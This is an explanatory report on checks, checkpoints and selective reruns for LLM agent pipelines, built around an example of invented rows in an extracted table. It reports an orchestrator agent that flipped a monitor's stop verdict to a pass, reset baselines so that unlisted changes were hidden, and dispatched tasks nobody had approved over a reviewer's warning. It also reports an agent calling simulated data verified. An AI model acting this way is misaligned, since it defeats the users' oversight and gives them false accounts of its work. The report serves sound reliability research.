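Intermediate files can also be inspected, a separate advantage that accuracy scores don't measure. If one call turned the 200 PDFs directly into a report, there would be no extracted table in which to look for the twelve rows, and a person would have only the sentence about 600 defects. But the table helps only if a person or program checks it against the PDFs. Otherwise the pipeline has the drawbacks of splitting the work into steps and little of the benefit.

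For a job like the inspection report, it therefore seems reasonable to keep a stage boundary where the output is easy to check against a source, such as after extraction. Scripts can do most of the cleaning and analysis, so those two steps could share a stage.

### When the agent runs its own checks

A check can also fail because the agent responsible for it ignores the result. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (November 2026), Abdo and Brom audited a workflow they had designed for Claude Code. The work goes through six stages, from a first decision to archiving, and the user has to approve each stage's document before the next stage begins. A reviewer agent checks each document for a fixed list of defects. An orchestrator then assigns each task to an executor agent, which may change only the files listed in the task.

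Before each round, the orchestrator records the path, size and modification time of every file in the output folder. After each block of tasks, it makes a new list and compares the two. The round should stop if a file has changed and no completed task had listed it.

The audit covers nine pieces of work in seven projects, including a Fortran program, Python software, two books and the paper itself. The orchestrator flagged 11 of the 247 comparisons.

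| Source of the unlisted change | Flagged comparisons | Rounds stopped by the check |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-storage software | 6 | 3 |
| The orchestrator, acting on the users' requests or with their authorization | 3 | 0 |
| A command that verified a task | 1 | 0 |
| The executor | 1 | 1 |

The executor had run a syntax check unprompted, which left some temporary files behind. Most of the other changes did not come from an agent going beyond its task, so a rule that stops for every unlisted change would interrupt work for harmless reasons. The orchestrator had to decide each time whether to continue, and it usually did.

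In one case the orchestrator recorded a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the original entry survived, but the orchestrator still went on to the next block. Abdo and Brom also found unlisted changes in comparisons that the orchestrator had recorded as clean. At least three times, it made a new starting list that already included changes from outside any task, so later comparisons could not reveal them.

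The reviewer raised many more objections, making 508 findings in 111 reviews across the four projects with surviving reports. Of these findings, 75 were serious enough to block the work. Fifteen of the 20 documents had a blocking finding at their first review. Common examples were technical claims with no evidence and verification steps that could not run as written. Nobody checked how many of the findings were real defects. The reviewer reported defects in all but five reviews, although its instructions describe finding none as the usual result.

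Agents did not always act on a valid finding. In one project, the orchestrator misread a vague reply from the users as permission to replace the figures in a chapter, and added four tasks. The reviewer warned that nobody had approved them. Within two minutes, the orchestrator edited the tasks and sent them to the executor without asking the users, who later had the replacement reversed.

The audit has no comparison group, so it cannot show what the controls prevented. The authors designed the workflow and were its only users, and Claude Code analyzed its own logs under their direction. The authors suggest that ordinary software should run the comparison and enforce the stop, using fingerprints of the files' contents instead of their sizes and dates, but they have not tested this.

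Even in that form, the comparison would show only which files had changed. It would catch an agent that saved the extracted table under the wrong name in the output folder, but it would miss the twelve invented rows, because the extraction task is supposed to write the file that contains them.

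## What restarting from a saved state can repair

Once a comparison with the PDFs has traced the invented rows to the extraction stage, the files need to be repaired. Restarting the whole job would waste a lot of work, because the file list and 188 of the extracted rows are sound. The alternative is to go back to a checkpoint, a saved state from which a person or a harness can inspect or restart a run. How much this repairs depends on what the checkpoint contains, whether the fault was already in it, and whether anything changes before the second attempt.

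### What a checkpoint contains

Different tools save different parts of a run. LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks for building agent workflows, save the state of the workflow. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested how these and three similar frameworks resume interrupted runs. System tools such as CRIU work at a lower level and save a running process.

| Saved state | What it would hold in the inspection job | What it leaves out |
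|---|---|---|
| Conversation and workflow state | The agent's messages and a note that it has processed 150 reports | The extracted table, if the state holds only its file path |
| Files | The extracted table as it stood after 150 reports | The agent's context and any running script |
| Running processes | A script partway through the PDFs, with the rows it holds in memory | Emails and other actions that have already left the computer |

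Restoring only the agent's conversation or only its output table can create a new error. Suppose the agent has extracted all 200 reports, and the harness returns the conversation to report 150 but not the table. The agent continues from report 151 and adds 50 duplicate rows. If the harness restores the table but not the conversation, the agent still has a record of finishing all 200 reports and may end the stage with 50 rows missing.

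### Restoring the context and the files together

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that avoids this mismatch. Each time the model is about to make a decision, AgentRewind saves a pair:

dₜ = (cₜ, sₜ)

Rewinding is an extra action that the agent can choose when it is stuck. The agent receives a list of checkpoints with a summary of what happened after each, picks one, and writes a note on what it has learned, such as which ideas failed. The system then restores the working folder to its state at that checkpoint, removes the later steps from the agent's context, and adds the note.

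In one test, an agent using GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a software library for FITS files, an image format from astronomy, and then produce a catalog. Six of the files were deliberately malformed, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. It ran the catalog program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six with valid images. Zhuang and colleagues compared three ways of continuing:

| Strategy | What happened | Requirements met in order |
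|---|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | The agent made new malformed files, but they did not match the originals | 9 of 10 |
| Start again with notes from earlier attempts | Each of 26 restarts recovered the six files but lost the finished repairs | 8 of 10 |
| Rewind to just before the catalog step | The agent kept the repairs, recovered the files and used the right setting | 10 of 10 |

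The main test used MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks built by the same team, each with 5 to 12 requirements. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4, including those for versions of AgentRewind with one part removed.

| | Tasks completed | Average progress through the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% | 81.4% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% | 94.3% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% | 63.5% |
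| Without restoring the context | 65.9% | 77.9% |
| Without the note on the failed attempt | 51.2% | 69.4% |

Restoring the context without the files gave a worse result than never rewinding, probably because the agent's changes were still on the disk but it no longer had a record of making them. Rewinding without the note was also worse than carrying on, since the agent could repeat the same mistake.

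Zhuang and colleagues tested repair more directly by continuing 50 stuck runs from identical copies. Agents that could rewind completed 30% of the runs, compared with 8% for agents that carried on from the point where they were stuck with a prompt to try something different.

The benchmark probably favors rewinding, because many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools cannot undo, such as overwriting a source file, though every task can be solved without it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers designed, rewinding raised the success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%, or about four more tasks out of 89. Starting again from the beginning gave only 70.8%.

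After each submission, the agents in MettleBench also received an automated message naming the first requirement they had not met. The inspection job provides no such message, so an extraction agent that has invented twelve rows has no reason to restart from a saved state.

### Repairing the twelve rows

A person or a harness can repair the inspection job in four steps:

1. Correct the faulty output, along with whatever caused it.
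2. Mark every file derived from that output as out of date.
3. Rerun the stages that produce those files, and no others.
4. Compare the new files with the old ones.

A restart has to begin with whatever caused the error. If the extraction instructions require a number in every row, rerunning the stage will probably produce invented numbers again. The user should add "unreadable" as an allowed value before the agent repeats the twelve extractions.

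| File | What happens to it | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| File list | Kept | 200 entries | 200 entries |
| Extracted table | Corrected | 200 defect counts | 188 counts and 12 marked "unreadable" |
| Cleaned table | Made again | 200 counts | 188 counts and 12 marked "unreadable" |
| Analysis file | Made again | 600 defects, with averages of 4.2 in 2024 and 2.8 in 2025 | 564 defects, with averages of 5.0 and 2.8 |
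| Written report | Made again | A fall of about a third | A fall of 44%, with a note on the twelve scans |

If the user also finds the paper originals and types in their counts, the same procedure gives the true figures.

Comparing the old and new tables in the last step can expose new damage. Only twelve rows should differ, and the 2025 average should stay the same because all the scans are from 2024. If that average changes, the rerun has probably altered a good row, which can happen when a model writes out a whole table. This comparison requires a copy of the old files. *MUSE* (2026) describes a tool for supervising data-science agents that makes the agent rerun everything after the corrected step and overwrite the files that are no longer valid.

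Correcting only the sentence in the report would be quicker, but it would leave the wrong averages in the analysis file, and the next report based on that file would repeat them. In a similar example from *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026), changing how a report groups its data into periods invalidates the totals, ratios, tables, conclusions and final checks that depend on the grouping.

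The second step depends on an accurate record of dependencies. Suppose the writing agent opened the extracted table to quote an example, although its instructions list only the analysis file. A repair based on those instructions would miss this dependency. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) suggests combining the declared inputs with a log of the files that agents opened, and rechecking more of the work when the effects are uncertain. It cites a database method called Delete and Rederive, which deletes every entry that a change might affect and then restores those that still have support.

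Some corrections change the task itself. If the user decides that cosmetic damage does not count as a defect, all 188 good rows must be checked again, even though no earlier step made a mistake. *CohortFlow* (2026), which describes an agent that selects patient groups for clinical research, points out that a dependency graph alone cannot show which earlier results remain valid after such a change.

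### Rerunning only the affected work

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *REVISE*, automated the second and third steps for cases where a user changes a request while agents are still working on it. Their system records which pieces of information each step read, and whether the step used them as data or to decide what to do next. When one of those pieces changes, REVISE finds the steps that read it and then every later step that used their results. It stops affected steps that are running, holds back those that have not started, and repeats those that have finished if the job still needs them. It keeps an earlier result x only under this condition:

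reuse(x) ⇒ valid(x) ∧ effectSafe(x)

Everything the step relied on must still be current, and any outside action it would take must still be allowed. REVISE checks this again just before it releases a result, in case another change has arrived. If the dependency record is incomplete, REVISE repeats everything after the earliest conflict, or the whole job if it cannot find a safe starting point.

Qi and colleagues compared REVISE with both of these cruder methods, using the model Qwen3-14B.

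| Reduction with REVISE | Compared with restarting the job | Compared with repeating everything after the earliest conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls, LangGraph application | 56.0% | 43.6% |
| Model calls, LLMCompiler application | 40.6% | 31.3% |
| Tokens, LLMCompiler application | 7.9% | 5.8% |

The much smaller saving in tokens suggests that most of the avoided calls were short. In a separate test on software projects, REVISE repeated about 13% less work than the second method, but the jobs took about as long to finish. All 15,939 test runs produced the same output as a full restart with the latest instructions. This is good evidence that REVISE did not keep outdated results, although 15,000 of the runs came from a single load test.

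Selective rerunning saves the most work when a job has independent branches. The stages of the inspection job form a single chain, so correcting the extracted table makes all three later files out of date. The saving comes from the extraction stage, where the agent needs to repeat only 12 of the 200 steps. If the other stages take 40 steps in total, the repair needs at most 52 steps instead of 240.

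Qi and colleagues also looked at 20 revisions from real programming sessions. In 13, the change affected the whole workflow or nearly everything after a certain point. Only six appeared to have some later work that was independent of the change. They did not choose these cases to be representative. REVISE also starts with a change a user requests, so it cannot help until somebody has found the invented rows.

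### How often to save

Frequent checkpoints reduce how much work an error can spoil, but each one takes time. Suppose a harness checks and saves the work after every T minutes. A check takes V minutes, a save takes C minutes, and silent errors occur at an average rate of r per minute of work.

Checking and saving add (V + C)/T minutes to each minute of work. An interval of T minutes contains an error with a probability of about rT, as long as errors are rare. The check finds the error at the end of the interval, so the agent has to repeat all T minutes. The expected loss is therefore rT × T minutes per interval, or rT for each minute of work. The total overhead is about

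(V + C)/T + rT

This is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives

T = √((V + C)/r)

If checking and saving together take 5 minutes and an error occurs every 500 minutes, the best interval between saves is √(5 × 500), or 50 minutes.

| Interval | Checking and saving | Repeated work | Total overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 2% | 52% |
| 25 minutes | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 50 minutes | 10% | 10% | 20% |
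| 100 minutes | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| 200 minutes | 2.5% | 40% | 42.5% |

The exact interval matters little, since an interval half or twice as long as the best one adds only five percentage points. If extraction took one minute per report, the agent could work in four batches of 50, checking and saving its work after each one.

Crashes need a different formula because the harness detects them immediately, without a check. On average, a crash comes halfway through an interval, so it wastes only T/2 minutes. The overhead is about C/T + rT/2, and the best interval is √(2C/r), which engineers call Young's formula. If a save takes 5 minutes and there is one crash every 500 minutes, the best interval is about 71 minutes and the overhead is 14%.

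The calculation for silent errors assumes that the check catches every error. If it catches only 80%, one error in five ends up in a checkpoint that the harness treats as good, and restarting from that checkpoint brings the error back. Older checkpoints are therefore worth keeping as well as the latest. A poor check can also make the job seem more efficient. If the harness tests only the format of the extracted table, it will pass the invented rows, the agent will repeat no work, and every later checkpoint will contain those rows.

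The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, but agents' mistakes tend to cluster. Several mistakes in one interval require only one repeat, so r should count clusters rather than individual mistakes.

### When a restart repeats the mistake

A restart helps only if the second attempt goes better than the first. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the November 2026 study of 95 failed runs, used an AI annotator to judge whether returning the agent's own state to just before the original fault would have been enough to repair each failure.

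| Expected result of restoring the agent's state | Runs |
|---|---|
| It would have been enough | 35 |
| The agent would have repeated a fault in its plan, its brief or its rule for stopping | 56 |
| The fault would have remained in information shared with other agents | 4 |

The invented rows could belong in either of the first two groups. If the agent misread one empty result and would probably not do so again, restoring its state may be enough. If it was following an instruction to put a number in every row, it would invent the rows again. The note in AgentRewind gives the agent a reason to act differently, which may be why removing the note lowered the success rate so much.

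The checkpoint also has to predate the fault. In the 88 runs from Who&When, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length, so a checkpoint saved shortly before the failure would usually have contained the fault.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence in the trajectory contradicted the mistake before the run failed. In 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the mistake occurred. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs. In 41 runs, an agent had received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. Together, these 60 runs make up 88% of the runs with evidence. In one run, an agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

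An agent, a tool or a checking program flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents responded to a problem or a doubt in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but no response completely removed the faulty information. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but was still based on the same false belief.

That last result follows partly from the choice of runs. The study included only failed runs and looked for the fault that led to each failure, so it would have missed any fault that an agent fully repaired. Zhao and colleagues found that most successful runs include a recovery from an error.

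The annotator also judged which controls could have detected and reached each fault. An independent judge with access to the unused evidence could have done so in 74% of the runs, and a fixed statement of the task and its limits in 67%. Checkpoints could have done so in only one run, presumably because saving a state does not reveal errors in it. Provenance records were the most direct remedy more often than any other control (20 runs), mainly for fabrications, since a rule against storing claims without a source would have rejected them.

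These figures are rough, mainly because the researchers did not rerun any agent with a control in place. The figures are judgments about what might have helped, made by separate instances of Claude that each read one run, and no human checked a sample of their records. In 59% of the Who&When runs, Claude placed the original fault within one step of the human label, though the two labels have slightly different definitions. Some of the runs had also ended in a content-filter crash. AgentRewind's 30% recovery rate comes from an experiment, but on different tasks and with feedback about what was wrong.

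The study's appendix uses a simple model to illustrate how much repair could matter. At each step, an error-free run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If agents never repair errors, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step, about 60% of runs survive. The probabilities are invented, but the comparison shows why a checkpoint is of little use without a way to detect errors.

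### Actions that a restart cannot undo

In 92 of the 95 runs, the agents acted only within their own system, and none of the failures involved harm outside it. But many real agents send emails, place orders or make payments. If the writing agent has already emailed the inspection report to a manager, restoring the files does not take back the email, and rerunning the stage may send a second one.

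The same problem can arise without a checkpoint. Suppose an agent sends a payment and the bank processes it, but the confirmation gets lost. If the agent assumes the payment failed and tries again, it pays twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two 2026 benchmarks of such situations. In UndoBench, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In LIMBO, when a request was still in progress or had arrived twice, leading models duplicated it in 56% to 74% of cases.

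The usual protection against duplicates is an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the receiving service recognize a repeated request and ignore it. Putting one on every request reduced duplicates in LIMBO from 28% to 4%. This is harder with agents because the model writes the request again on each attempt. If the harness calculates the key from the wording, a small change produces a new key and the service treats the request as new. The harness should create the key once for each intended action and save it outside the model's context.

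A harness can also queue outside actions until the checks pass. In the inspection job, it would email the report only after someone has compared the extracted table with the PDFs. An action that has already happened can only be offset by a second action, such as a refund or a corrected report. AgentRewind restores only the working folder and cannot undo network requests, but it avoids repeating the actions before the chosen checkpoint by taking their results from its log.

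### What frameworks do when they resume

Frameworks differ in whether they repeat completed work after an interruption. In July 2026, Khan tested five of them, replacing the language models with simple programs and counting every outside action in a separate log.

| Framework | What its documentation promises | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI 1.15.2 (checkpoint feature) | It resumes without repeating completed work | It repeated a completed step |
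| LangGraph 1.2.9 | It does not repeat steps that succeeded | It kept this promise after a pause for approval, but repeated a completed step after a crash |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 (waiting for an event) | Earlier work in a step may run again | It repeated that work, as documented |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | It can resume interrupted runs | It could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step |

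The fifth, AutoGen AgentChat, repeated no actions in the restore test. CrewAI ran a step twice, which would be easy to miss because the framework rebuilt the workflow's state from its starting values and the final state looked correct. If that step charged a credit card, the customer would pay twice, and only the separate log would show it.

LangGraph also kept the original decision when someone returned to an earlier approval to change it. Khan answered yes at a checkpoint, went back to it and answered no, and LangGraph used the first answer both times. The fault also appeared in all 80 tests with two Claude models. When 16 processes answered the same pending approval at once, the approved action ran 16 times in each of ten trials.

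These results apply to the particular versions and features that Khan tested, and later versions may behave differently. Khan plans to release the test code publicly when the paper is published. Until then, reviewers can ask for access.

### What the formal work guarantees

Khan wrote six rules for how a framework should resume a run. They include continuing from the saved state, running each outside action at most once, refusing to save data in an invalid format, and always making the same recovery decision from the same saved record. A program checked 7.4 million possible states in a model of a system that follows these rules and found no violations, and a separate proof covers runs of any length. Both results apply to a reference design and do not establish that CrewAI, LangGraph or any other existing framework follows the rules.

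Khan also proved that frameworks cannot make some guarantees without extra information. A second answer to the same approval may be an accidental repeat, which the framework should ignore, or a deliberate request to try another branch, which it should carry out. When the two messages are identical, no framework can always choose correctly, so the deliberate request needs a marker that distinguishes it from a repeat.

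*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses the wider question of whether a run can safely return to an earlier state at all. In its example, an agent has permission to buy one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, gets the purchase approved and authorizes a payment to one supplier, then returns to the checkpoint to compare another supplier. If the harness restores only the files, the agent may ask for the same approval again or buy a second laptop.

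The method uses a record of past actions that the agent cannot alter. It lists every way the task could still finish within the rules, then removes any that could leave a required result impossible to complete. Those that remain define exactly what the agent may do next. If none remain, the method produces a proof that the restart cannot be safe. The record must also show which requests refer to the same real action, so that the harness can tell whether a new request concerns the laptop it has already approved.

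This guarantee holds only if every outside action passes through the controlled system and the policy covers the actions that matter. Zheng and colleagues checked central parts of the proof by computer and ran 19 tests of the program, but this is far from using it in a real purchasing system.

Neither set of rules requires the saved information to be true. An invented defect count of 3 has a valid format and involves no forbidden action, so a system that meets all these conditions would restore the twelve rows exactly as the agent wrote them.
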